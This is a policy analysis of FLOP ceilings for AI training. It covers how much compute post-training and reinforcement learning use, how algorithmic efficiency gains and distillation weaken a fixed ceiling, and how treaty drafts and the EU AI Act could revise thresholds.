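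Since then, some developers have used far more compute for post-training than went into the original model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, until post-training had used more compute than pretraining. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the later model's compute went into the company's additional training and reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.5.

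| Model | Share of compute after the original pretraining | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 0.2% | chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 5% | chip-hours |
| EngGPT2, 2026 | 1.6% | chip-hours |
| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | over 50% | company statement |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | 85%, including continued pretraining | company statement |

If Kimi K2.5 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly as much as DeepSeek-V3, Cursor's part of Composer 2.5 would come to 1.7 × 10^25. That would make it one of the larger training efforts in the table, although Cursor pretrained no new model. The resulting model was strong, at least at programming. Cursor reports that it scored 79.8% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a test of fixing real software, compared with 80.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It did worse on Terminal-Bench, another programming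 test, scoring 69.3% to GPT-5.5's 82.7%. Cursor made these comparisons itself, on the kind of task it trained the model for, and they don't show frontier ability in general.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a large open model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, cost $2.6 million. At $2 per chip-hour, a common assumption, that would buy 1.3 million chip-hours, or about 1 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s at 20% to 40% utilisation. Generating the model's attempts at each task took 43.8% of the cost, updating the parameters took 43.5%, and grading the attempts took 12.7%, so a facility that counted only the updates would miss more than half the job.

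During this training, the model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. A smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, rose from 48.7 to 65.7 in training that cost $0.9 million. Both scores rose steadily with spending, so a limit of 10^23 FLOP would probably have prevented most of the larger model's gain, since its run used about 10 to 20 times that much compute.

The largest companies publish less, but the available evidence supports the same conclusion. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models, and by a similar factor between Grok 3 and Grok 4. If only a tenth of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning, that would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than seven times the compute used to train Apertus 70B from scratch.

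The research firm SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training accounted for all its gains over 18 months. OpenAI has not published enough to confirm this. Consistent with this claim, Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5 because OpenAI chose to scale up post-training. If SemiAnalysis is right, a cap on pretraining alone, as Heim and Koessler proposed for regulators, could have been in force throughout those 18 months without slowing OpenAI's progress.

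### How reinforcement learning scales

Whether this continues depends on how much additional reinforcement learning can achieve. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, in what they describe as the first large systematic study of it. They trained models to solve mathematics problems with checkable answers and measured how often each model succeeded on problems it had not seen. Prediction error in pretraining falls along a smooth curve with no obvious end, but a success rate cannot exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

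gain from training = largest possible gain × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the amount that gives half of the largest possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a tenth of C_mid gives 9% of the largest possible gain, and ten times C_mid gives 91%.

A ceiling below C_mid would therefore remove most of the improvement, while one far above it would have little effect. But C_mid varies with the model, the data and the method, so operators cannot calculate it once and use it for every applicant. Khatri and colleagues found that performance levelled off at a higher maximum with a larger base model, and with some changes of method. Under a fixed post-training limit, the applicant with the strongest base model would probably get the strongest result.

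The curves predicted results well. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, fitted the curve to the first half of the run and found that it closely matched the second. An operator could use this method to estimate a long run's final results early. However, it predicts success on the kind of problem used in training and gives little information about other abilities. The test also extended the curve only two- or threefold, which gives limited support for predictions about runs a hundred times larger.

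The study is an awkward case for a facility meant to support science. It used NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, which can do roughly 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100. At 20% to 40% utilisation, the longest run took about 2 to 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the whole study took around 10^24, as much as ESM3. The study was ordinary academic work in that it published its methods and results, but it examined how to make reinforcement learning more effective, which is close to what members of a frontier cap would want to slow down.

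Reinforcement learning may not keep taking a larger share. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that reinforcement learning provides about a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining. A model can learn something from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning on a hard task it might write a million tokens and then learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit. The ratio gets worse as tasks become longer.

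The argument is convincing about inefficiency, but a little information can be very valuable if it concerns a skill that developers badly want. R1 and Composer 2.5 both improved greatly despite this inefficiency. Developers are also finding ways to get more information from each attempt. Xiaomi, for example, uses detailed grading where a test would give only a pass or fail.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of training to study how best to divide a fixed compute budget. In this model, pretraining always gets the largest share. The share for reinforcement learning first grows as the total budget increases and then shrinks, and better pretraining makes more reinforcement learning worthwhile. Real training may not follow this pattern, but Cursor's plans fit it. Cursor spent most of Composer 2.5's compute on further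 training of another company's model, then announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch.

Someone setting a ceiling doesn't need to resolve this disagreement, because even if pretraining keeps the largest share of the total, a small share of a frontier budget would exceed any limit designed for fine-tuning. A separate post-training limit would still be useful, and developers should report enough to apply it. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) recommends that reinforcement learning papers state the total FLOP and how much of it went to writing attempts, updating the model and grading. Few do so now, so the table uses chip-hours and dollars for the reinforcement learning rows.

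### What each ceiling lets through

A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP allows ordinary fine-tuning, the Olmo 3 post-training data and perhaps GraphCast, but none of the new language models in the table. At 10^23, EngGPT2 fits easily, and the brain-imaging project and Lucie 7B only just fit, provided the operators calculate FLOP from the models' design. At 10^24, Olmo 3 7B, xTrimoPGLM, the continued training of Apertus and the reinforcement learning behind R1 also fit. ESM3, Evo 2 and Apertus 70B need a ceiling of 10^25, and a ceiling of 10^27 allows everything in the table.

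Of these ceilings, only 10^25 allows all the science and public models but not Grok 4, which took about fifty times that much compute. But 10^25 would also have allowed DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier when it came out, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro's reinforcement learning. Apertus 70B used several times as much new compute as MiMo's reinforcement learning, so any single ceiling on new compute that allows Apertus would also allow MiMo's reinforcement learning.

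A facility could distinguish permitted jobs from frontier training by setting separate compute limits for new models and for post-training. With limits of 10^25 FLOP for new models and 10^23 FLOP for post-training, it could accept Apertus 70B, ESM3 and Evo 2 and refuse MiMo and R1. But some public projects also use a lot of compute for post-training. The reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs. If those were H100s, the run used between 1 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the facility would probably have refused it.

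Apertus 1.5 is a stronger example. Xu and colleagues continued the pretraining of the 70-billion-parameter model on another two trillion tokens so that it could handle images, sound and longer documents. That took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than eight times a post-training limit of 10^23. The smaller version, with 8 billion parameters and four trillion extra tokens, took 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP and would also exceed the limit. Under those two limits, the Swiss universities could train a new 70-billion-parameter model from scratch but could not update their existing one, even though the update takes an eighth as much compute.

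The one-third rule would allow both updates, because they used about 12% and 27% of the original training compute. An ancestry limit of 10^24 would allow the smaller one, whose total is about 9 × 10^23, and refuse the larger. Neither result depends on how close the base model is to the frontier, which is what the members care about. A facility could set the post-training limit at 10^23 for strong base models and, after a review, allow up to 10^24 for models that are clearly behind. R1's base would have counted as strong at the time, and Apertus would not have. Somebody would have to keep the list of strong models up to date, but this is easier than judging what every new run might produce, since the base models already exist and anyone with access can test them.

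### Simulation

Scientific computing centres also run many jobs that do not train models. A machine that sustains 10^18 operations a second performs 10^24 in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. If a ceiling of 10^24 operations applied to all computing, a climate group using such a machine could reach it in that time without training a model.

At full speed, the main part of Alps, the Swiss supercomputer used for Apertus, would reach 10^24 operations in 27 days. It has 10,752 NVIDIA chips and can deliver about 434 million billion 64-bit operations a second, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). Climate programs usually run well below a machine's full speed because they spend much of their time moving data, so an actual simulation could take several times longer. But if 64-bit operations were converted to 16-bit ones by length, each would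 count as four, and the machine would reach 10^24 in about a week at full speed.

The solution is to write the ceiling as a limit on training. The draft treaty does this, and MIRI adds that it doesn't want thresholds low enough to interfere with computing unrelated to AI. Limits on a machine's speed are harder to confine to AI. *A Narrow Path* would ban speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, and those 10,752 chips have a combined 16-bit peak of about 1.06 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If that limit applied to a whole machine at its peak, it would rule out an existing public supercomputer, whatever its users were running.

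Some jobs mix simulation and training. When a model learns from the output of a finished simulation, only the training should count toward the ceiling. The case is less straightforward when a robot controller learns by trial and error in a simulated world, because the simulation responds to the model at every step. Erben and colleagues' rule counts anything that depends on the model's current state, so it seems to include the simulator's operations. It would be better to count only the operations of the model and its grader. Simulating detailed physics can take a huge amount of arithmetic, but a controller with a few million parameters is still a small model.

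Exempting simulation gives applicants a reason to describe training as simulation. One thing operators can check is the number format, because most climate models rely heavily on 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, while language models train at 16 bits or fewer. On Alps, peak speed at 16 bits is about 24 times the peak at 64 bits. If a job described as a 64-bit ocean model spends most of its time on 8-bit matrix multiplication, the operators should stop it and look at the code. Some newer simulation programs use low precision for part of their work, so operators who see an unexpected format should question the applicant before assuming cheating.

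## How efficiency gains weaken a fixed ceiling

A ceiling in FLOP limits the arithmetic in a training run, but developers keep improving architectures, training procedures and data, so the same amount of arithmetic produces better models. The combined effect is usually called algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability.

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. After t years, a run at the ceiling C produces a model that would originally have needed

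equivalent compute = C × g^t

To hold the permitted capability constant, the operators would have to lower the ceiling to

compensated ceiling = C / g^t

If training efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years to stay as strict as it was at the start.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post for MIRI, Scher (2025) compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. The newer model took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed it but blocked the older, weaker model. The newer model writes out long chains of reasoning, which makes each answer more expensive, but a training ceiling doesn't count this cost of the improvement.

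How much efficiency gains weaken a fixed ceiling depends on what happens outside it. A facility capped at 10^24 FLOP falls further behind companies that have the same efficiency gains and also increase their compute fivefold a year. If the members only want to keep the newest frontier models out of their own facility while other countries and companies continue, a fixed ceiling therefore becomes stricter over time. The ceiling weakens when it is judged against a standard that doesn't move, such as a set level of danger or a frontier frozen by an international agreement. A worldwide cap is therefore most exposed to efficiency gains if it succeeds in stopping large runs.

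### How fast efficiency improves

The most quoted estimate of efficiency gains is a factor of three a year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used a scaling law based on a model's size and the amount of its training data. They assumed that better methods act like extra size and extra data, growing exponentially with time, and estimated the growth from models released between 2012 and 2023. The study covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models appeared, so it mainly describes past progress.

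The figure is uncertain even as a description of the past. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, a 2026 newsletter article, gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 using updated data. It also reports researcher Parker Whitfill's objection that the 2024 method wrongly treats all laboratories as equally good at any given date, and that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

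Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about six a year. Any single test is too hard for old models or too easy for new ones, so they combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. Each model's capability score then depends on its training compute and the quality of its methods:

score = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much the score rises with compute, and b stands for everything else, including algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by

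g = exp(Δb / k)

The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way, which gives an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so g is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the average k is based on only twelve models, from three generations of Meta's Llama. Using Llama 2 alone gives a g of 4, using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

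Scher used a simpler method. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, he found the least compute any developer had yet used to reach it, and drew a line through the successive records from 2023 to 2025. At the median slope, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average using his own subjective weights gave a factor of about 60. His overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

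Fitting a line to a few records can produce absurd results. At one score, the rate came out at about 30,000 a year because xAI's Grok 3 set the first record and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute. Nobody thinks developers became ten times more efficient in that week. A critic replied that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The median is clearly the safer figure.

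Scher and the critic then made forecasts that were closer than their argument suggested. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher expected a model to match its score a year later with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the critic expected about 3 × 10^23, nearly 13 times less than DeepSeek used. If either was right, a 10^24 ceiling that would have blocked the DeepSeek model would, a year later, allow a model with the same score to be trained well under the limit.

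The estimates of 6 and 16 treat distillation differently. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis because the student's own training compute understates what went into it. Scher included them, reasoning that anyone catching up will use existing models. This choice cannot explain much of the gap, because when Ho and colleagues put distilled models back in, their estimate was about 5.

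A bigger reason is probably that the two methods follow different models. Scher follows the model trained with the least compute at each level of capability, while Ho and colleagues' main result follows the most capable models at each date. When they switched to the models with the most efficient methods, their estimate rose to 9. When they tried something close to Scher's method, the median was 10, with results from 2 to 400. Scher's index also gives weight to recent skills such as using software tools, which few developers were training for in 2023. He scored reasoning models at their highest effort, and his compute figures mostly leave out post-training. These choices all make recent models look more efficient.

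Scher's question, how little compute someone needs to reproduce an existing capability, is the more relevant one for a ceiling. A facility that counts the teacher model's compute in distillation should expect a somewhat lower rate of efficiency gain, because that compute would offset part of the saving.

Later work has not settled the number. Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though its author says the guess might change from day to day. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates of 3, 3.5 and 10 without choosing between them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three more at the low end: about 2.8 a year, implied by an earlier Epoch AI figure; 4, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and 3, estimated from the prices of open models.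 Prices reflect the cost of running a model, though, and may fall at a different rate from the cost of training one.

### What the rates do to a ceiling

The table applies these rates to ceilings of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The target is 5 × 10^26, about the compute of Grok 4.

| Efficiency gain per year | A run of 10^24 matches 5 × 10^26 after | A run of 10^25 matches 5 × 10^26 after | A compensated ceiling falls from 10^24 to 10^23 in |
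|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 years | 3.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 3.5 years | 2.2 years | 15 months |
| 10 | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 12 months |
| 16 | 2.2 years | 1.4 years | 10 months |
| 60 | 1.5 years | 11 months | 7 months |

The 500-fold gap in the second column corresponds to about 1.04 points on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, almost exactly the difference between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. The frontier has been rising by about 0.55 points a year, and they estimate that it would have risen by 0.3 points a year with no growth in training compute, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. By the central estimate, freezing compute would have slowed progress by a little under half.

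Raising the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^25 would admit Apertus 70B and the largest known biology models, but it would shorten the protection by between about six months and two years. That may be acceptable if g is 3. If g is 60, neither ceiling blocks 2025 capabilities for much more than eighteen months, and the members would need some way to revise the ceiling whatever they chose at the start.

These dates mark when models would match on tests. A small model that equals Grok 4's average score might still know fewer facts or handle unfamiliar work less well, especially if its developers tuned it to the tests. Epoch AI's article treats this as a reason to trim the estimates, but only slightly, because models can apply some of what they learn to new tasks.

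### Whether science keeps pace

Lowering the ceiling keeps the permitted capability constant, but it can push out scientific jobs that stay the same size. Suppose that a job needs J FLOP today and that efficiency in its own field improves by a factor h each year. It fits under the compensated ceiling as long as

J / C ≤ (h / g)^t

If h equals g, the job shrinks as fast as the ceiling and always fits. If efficiency improves more slowly in science, so that h is less than g, the right-hand side falls until the job no longer fits.

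Training the protein model xTrimoPGLM took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If protein modelling became no more efficient, a ceiling that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold each year would exclude a repeat of that run within six months. If the ceiling fell 60-fold each year, it would exclude the run in less than seven weeks. A weather model like GraphCast, at about 10^22 FLOP, would stay under the ceiling for 4.2 years at the slower rate and just over a year at the faster one.

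None of the estimates above measures h for biology or weather. The nearest evidence comes from image recognition. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* cites Hernandez and Brown (2020), who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. That is a factor of about 1.7 a year. If h were 1.7 and g were 6, xTrimoPGLM would fit under the ceiling for about five months and GraphCast for about 3.6 years. But the measured rate depends on how hard the target is. An easy target understates progress because early models could reach it just by adding compute, while nearly all the improvement on a hard target seems to come from better methods.

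How much science benefits from efficiency gains depends partly on where they come from. A better optimiser or a faster way to handle long sequences may help a DNA model as much as a chatbot, but cleaner web pages and practice questions written by a stronger language model won't. Epoch AI's article argues that better data accounts for most of the recent progress in language models. If that is right, science probably gains more slowly than language models do, and a single ceiling that falls to keep up with language models would shut out scientific training runs because of progress they didn't share.

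This is a good argument for separate ceilings. A year of progress on web data makes a 10^24 language model more capable but barely improves a 10^24 protein model, so the operators could lower the limit for language models and leave the one for protein models unchanged. Reviewers would have to confirm that a job is training a protein model, but that is far easier than estimating h for every field.

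Ordinary fine-tuning has more room. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 4 × 10^20 FLOP. A post-training limit that started at 10^23 FLOP would take about five years to fall to that level if it fell by a factor of 3 each year, or sixteen months if it fell by a factor of 60 each year.

Nobody has a good estimate of how fast a post-training limit weakens, because developers publish too little about their post-training compute. Epoch AI's article cites work suggesting that a single post-training technique can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and that early reasoning training matched about a tenfold increase on some science and mathematics tests. A limit of 10^23 on post-training could therefore become outdated after one or two discoveries.

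### Whether small runs gain as much as large ones

The calculations above use one rate of efficiency gain for runs of every size. Gundlach and colleagues challenge this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). According to Epoch AI's article, they compared the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Switching to a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. Most of the total gain they found came from the transformer and a later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues report the result as a factor of 1.5 a year for small runs and 2.5 for frontier runs, in pretraining only.

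On this account, some of what looks like steady invention came from developers applying a few old ideas at larger scales, where they save more compute. A cap would stop the scaling and, with it, that part of the gain. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, it would take about 15 years for a run of 10^24 FLOP to match one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At a factor of 2.5 a year, it would take just under seven.

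The evidence is thinner than those figures suggest. The experiments ran between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated five orders of magnitude to reach 10^23. Their study also places the frontier at roughly 10^23, so it treats a run of 10^24 as large. The slower rate applies to much smaller runs, so it is some reassurance about runs on a handful of unmonitored chips but very little about a ceiling of 10^24. The experiments also left out post-training and did not test improvements in data.

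There is some direct evidence that small runs have gained a lot from algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues say that it cut the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of 2.5 a year, the same as the estimate for frontier runs. Ho and colleagues also grouped models by training compute and measured how fast the best score rose in each group. It rose fastest, by 1.6 points a year, in the group around 10^23 FLOP, and slowest, by 0.1, in a group with only slightly more compute, around 3.5 × 10^23. Most groups up to about 2 × 10^25 gained between 0.3 and 0.8 points a year. Ho and colleagues say they have too little data to test whether progress depends on scale, and the scattered results are consistent with that.

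A cap would also change what researchers work on. Until now, a technique that improved only small models was of little use to a company about to train a very large one. If nobody may exceed 10^24 FLOP, the best researchers will spend their time on runs of that size. They will also be able to test ideas at full scale many times, which frontier developers can rarely do. Past efficiency gains at 10^24 FLOP could then be a poor guide to future ones.

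On the other hand, research uses a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. A limit on total compute could slow those experiments considerably, while a limit on each run would not affect most of them.

The rate can also change over time. In Ho and colleagues' data, frontier capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, around the time developers moved towards reasoning models, although their test for such changes often gives false alarms. AI systems that do research could speed up progress further. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would start to accelerate by itself if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents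 appeared is 9%, and they think the figure has been rising. A ceiling on training does little to prevent this acceleration, because researchers can keep using the models they already have.

For general-purpose runs near 10^24 FLOP, it seems defensible to plan for efficiency gains of 3× to 16× a year. This range leaves out an estimate of 1.5×, which comes from experiments about a million times smaller, and one of 60×, which is an average raised by a few extreme results.

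### Revising the ceiling

The simplest remedy is to write the formula into the rules and let the ceiling fall automatically. Applicants could then plan ahead, and nobody would have to negotiate each reduction. But choosing g is difficult. After two years, a ceiling that began at 10^24 would be 1.1 × 10^23 with g set at 3, and 2.8 × 10^20 with g set at 60. The lower ceiling would not allow even fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens. Because estimates of g differ so widely, an automatic schedule would probably either protect too little or close the facility to most AI research.

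David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, has suggested a cap that rises on a schedule, with fast reductions after discoveries that make training more efficient. The increases would let people benefit from larger models as safety work progressed. But if the cap doubles each year while training efficiency triples (g = 3), the best permitted model improves as if compute were growing sixfold a year, so whoever sets the schedule still needs an estimate of g.

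Fast reductions in the ceiling are better suited to sudden jumps in efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. To offset that, regulators would have to lower a 10^24 ceiling to 1.4 × 10^23. This works only if officials hear about the discovery and can measure its value. A company might keep it secret, and its value may not be obvious at first. For example, according to Epoch AI's article, reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, and it became important only with much stronger models.

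The MIRI draft has an emergency procedure for this. The head of its technical body can change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. Even if g is 60, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of only 1.4 in thirty days, so the procedure is fast enough. The approval step is the weak point, because either country could end a reduction by withholding its consent, and the country whose researchers made the discovery would have the most to gain from doing so.

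Under the same draft, officials could check whether the thresholds are out of date by testing models trained between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP for abilities that runs of that size did not previously produce. This is better than relying on a published estimate of g because it measures what the permitted runs can do. But it may not give much warning if the first sign of trouble is a dangerous model that someone has already trained.

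The European Union has a slower procedure. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission must amend the 10^25 threshold when technology changes, for example when algorithms improve. It does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block within three months, extendable to six. In six months, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.7 if g is 3 and by 7.7 if it is 60, and the Commission needs time to draft the change first. This delay is tolerable for a threshold that triggers paperwork. The threshold is also supposed to reflect the state of the art, so if companies keep increasing their compute, the Commission may have more reason to raise it than to lower it, whereas a ceiling meant to hold capability constant can only move down.

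Lowering the ceiling in a world treaty can also require inspectors to monitor smaller sites. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, that efficiency gains also shrink the cluster needed to train a dangerous model in secret. The treaty's unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 73 days to reach 10^23. If the threshold fell to 10^23, inspectors would have to monitor anyone with more than one or two H100s to restore the two-year delay. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable even if possible.

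A shared facility can revise its rules more easily, because it controls its own machines and has few members to persuade. It could review the ceiling every six months and let approved jobs finish, so that a reduction doesn't interrupt work in progress. It could also run its own test of efficiency gains by checking how much compute the best current methods need to match last year's result from a 10^22 FLOP run. A run of that size would take about 7,000 H100-hours. If gains are smaller in small runs, this test would understate the change at 10^24 FLOP, so the operators should also check what their largest permitted models can do.

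### Restricting the research

All these procedures respond to efficiency gains after they happen. The MIRI draft would restrict research into better training methods to prevent the gains. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that if only compute were limited, better algorithms would keep improving capabilities. They worry about steady progress, sudden jumps with little warning, and entirely new approaches to AI that might need far less compute.

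Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict research to some degree if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. That is too strong if g is 3, since it would then take more than five years before a training run under a ceiling of 10^24 could produce the equivalent of Grok 4. The claim is more plausible for a ceiling set just below the level where danger begins. Barnett also classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can raise a ceiling that proves too strict, but they cannot make researchers forget a method once it has spread. This is the best argument for restricting the research before anyone is sure that doing so is necessary.

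Enforcement would be hard. Researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, as Barnett notes, and states may not open classified programmes to foreign inspectors. According to Scher and colleagues, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so inspectors could interview many of them and encourage whistleblowers. But tracking these people would achieve much less if AI systems can do the research.

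The importance of data makes it harder to decide what to restrict. The draft includes data selection and data generation among the methods it may restrict, which makes sense if better data is behind most of the recent gains. But many people improve data without trying to advance AI. For example, a library that corrects errors in its scanned books also makes them better training material. A ban that covered such work would be very intrusive, but one that covered only algorithms might miss the larger source of progress.

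Restrictions would also affect h. If they stopped general work on architectures and optimisers, scientific models would lose those improvements too, though the ceiling would no longer have to fall to offset them. This may be a good trade for a group whose job already fits under the ceiling, because it would continue to fit. A group that needs a model ten times more efficient than today's would be worse off. The draft's exceptions for narrow scientific uses would help if officials could tell which methods will stay in their field, but the transformer was developed for translating text and is now used in both protein models and chatbots.

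A single facility cannot stop efficiency research elsewhere, but it can decide whether to host such research. Members who want to slow frontier development could refuse projects like the reinforcement learning study by Khatri and colleagues, whose main product is a better way to train general-purpose models, and still accept a biology group that improves its own architecture along the way. Reviewers would sometimes misjudge which kind of project they were considering, and they could not undo the mistake once the results were published.

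## What distillation lets a small run achieve

Better methods take years to close the gap between a small run and a frontier model. Distillation is faster, because the student copies an ability that another model already has. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary language model to solve competition mathematics well, using 1,000 worked examples from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10^19 FLOP. That is a thousandth of the draft treaty's lowest threshold. It is also a quarter of what the chemistry group needs for its fine-tuning job, so any limit on run size that allows the chemistry job would also allow the *s1* run.

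### Three ways to learn from a teacher

In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them token by token, as in any fine-tuning. This needs only the teacher's text, so it works with a closed model that the applicant can use only over the internet.

The second form trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. After "The capital of France is", a teacher might give "Paris" 95%, "Lyon" 1% and every other token less. Matching all of these gives the student more information per token than ordinary training, which uses only the fact that the next word was "Paris". But someone has to run the teacher over all the training text and record its probabilities, and companies with closed models rarely release these in full.

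In the third form, called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores them. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for post-training, the teacher's job is to state how likely it would have been to choose each token that the student chose. The score for a token is

penalty = ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability)

If the student gave a token 60% and the teacher would have given it 6%, the penalty is ln(10), or about 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the figures are reversed, the penalty is −2.3 and training makes it more likely.

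This third form, on-policy distillation, combines the advantages of two older methods by giving the student feedback on every token of its own attempts. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the methods by who writes the text and how much feedback it gets. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student gets feedback on every token but studies text it would seldom have written, so it doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, it practises on its own attempts but may learn only whether each one succeeded.

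All three save compute because the teacher has already done the search for answers that work. To train R1, DeepSeek had the model write 16 attempts at each question, many of them thousands of tokens long, and reinforced the ones that worked. A student that learns from R1's successful answers doesn't have to generate all the failed attempts again.

### The models distilled from R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, tested how much of R1's ability smaller models could gain through distillation. They collected about 600,000 reasoning samples by having a partly trained R1 answer each question several times and keeping only the correct answers. They added about 200,000 samples on writing, translation and other subjects, then fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the combined data, without reinforcement learning.

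The developers trained the 32-billion-parameter student on 800,000 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all, and went through them two or three times. Each pass took 6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion, or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, so the whole job took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. That is a fifth of the 10^22 at which the draft treaty starts to require approval, and a fiftieth to a hundredth of the compute for R1's reinforcement learning.

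Creating the dataset took another 5,000 chip-hours, or 4 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP at 20% to 40% utilisation. That is probably more compute than training the student took, but the two together would still fall just below 10^22 FLOP.

The table compares five of these students with their teacher and with s1. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, GPQA Diamond tests science at PhD level, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The compute figures are estimates and cover only the reasoning training.

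| Model | Compute for reasoning training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024, for comparison | none | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| s1-32B | 1 × 10^19 | 56.7% | 59.6% | not given |
| R1 student, Qwen 1.5B | 1 × 10^20 | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | 5 × 10^20 | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| R1 student, Qwen 14B | 9 × 10^20 | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
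| R1 student, Qwen 32B | 2 × 10^21 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 student, Llama 70B | 5 × 10^21 | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 32B with its own reinforcement learning | about 7 × 10^21 | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 1 to 2 × 10^23 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

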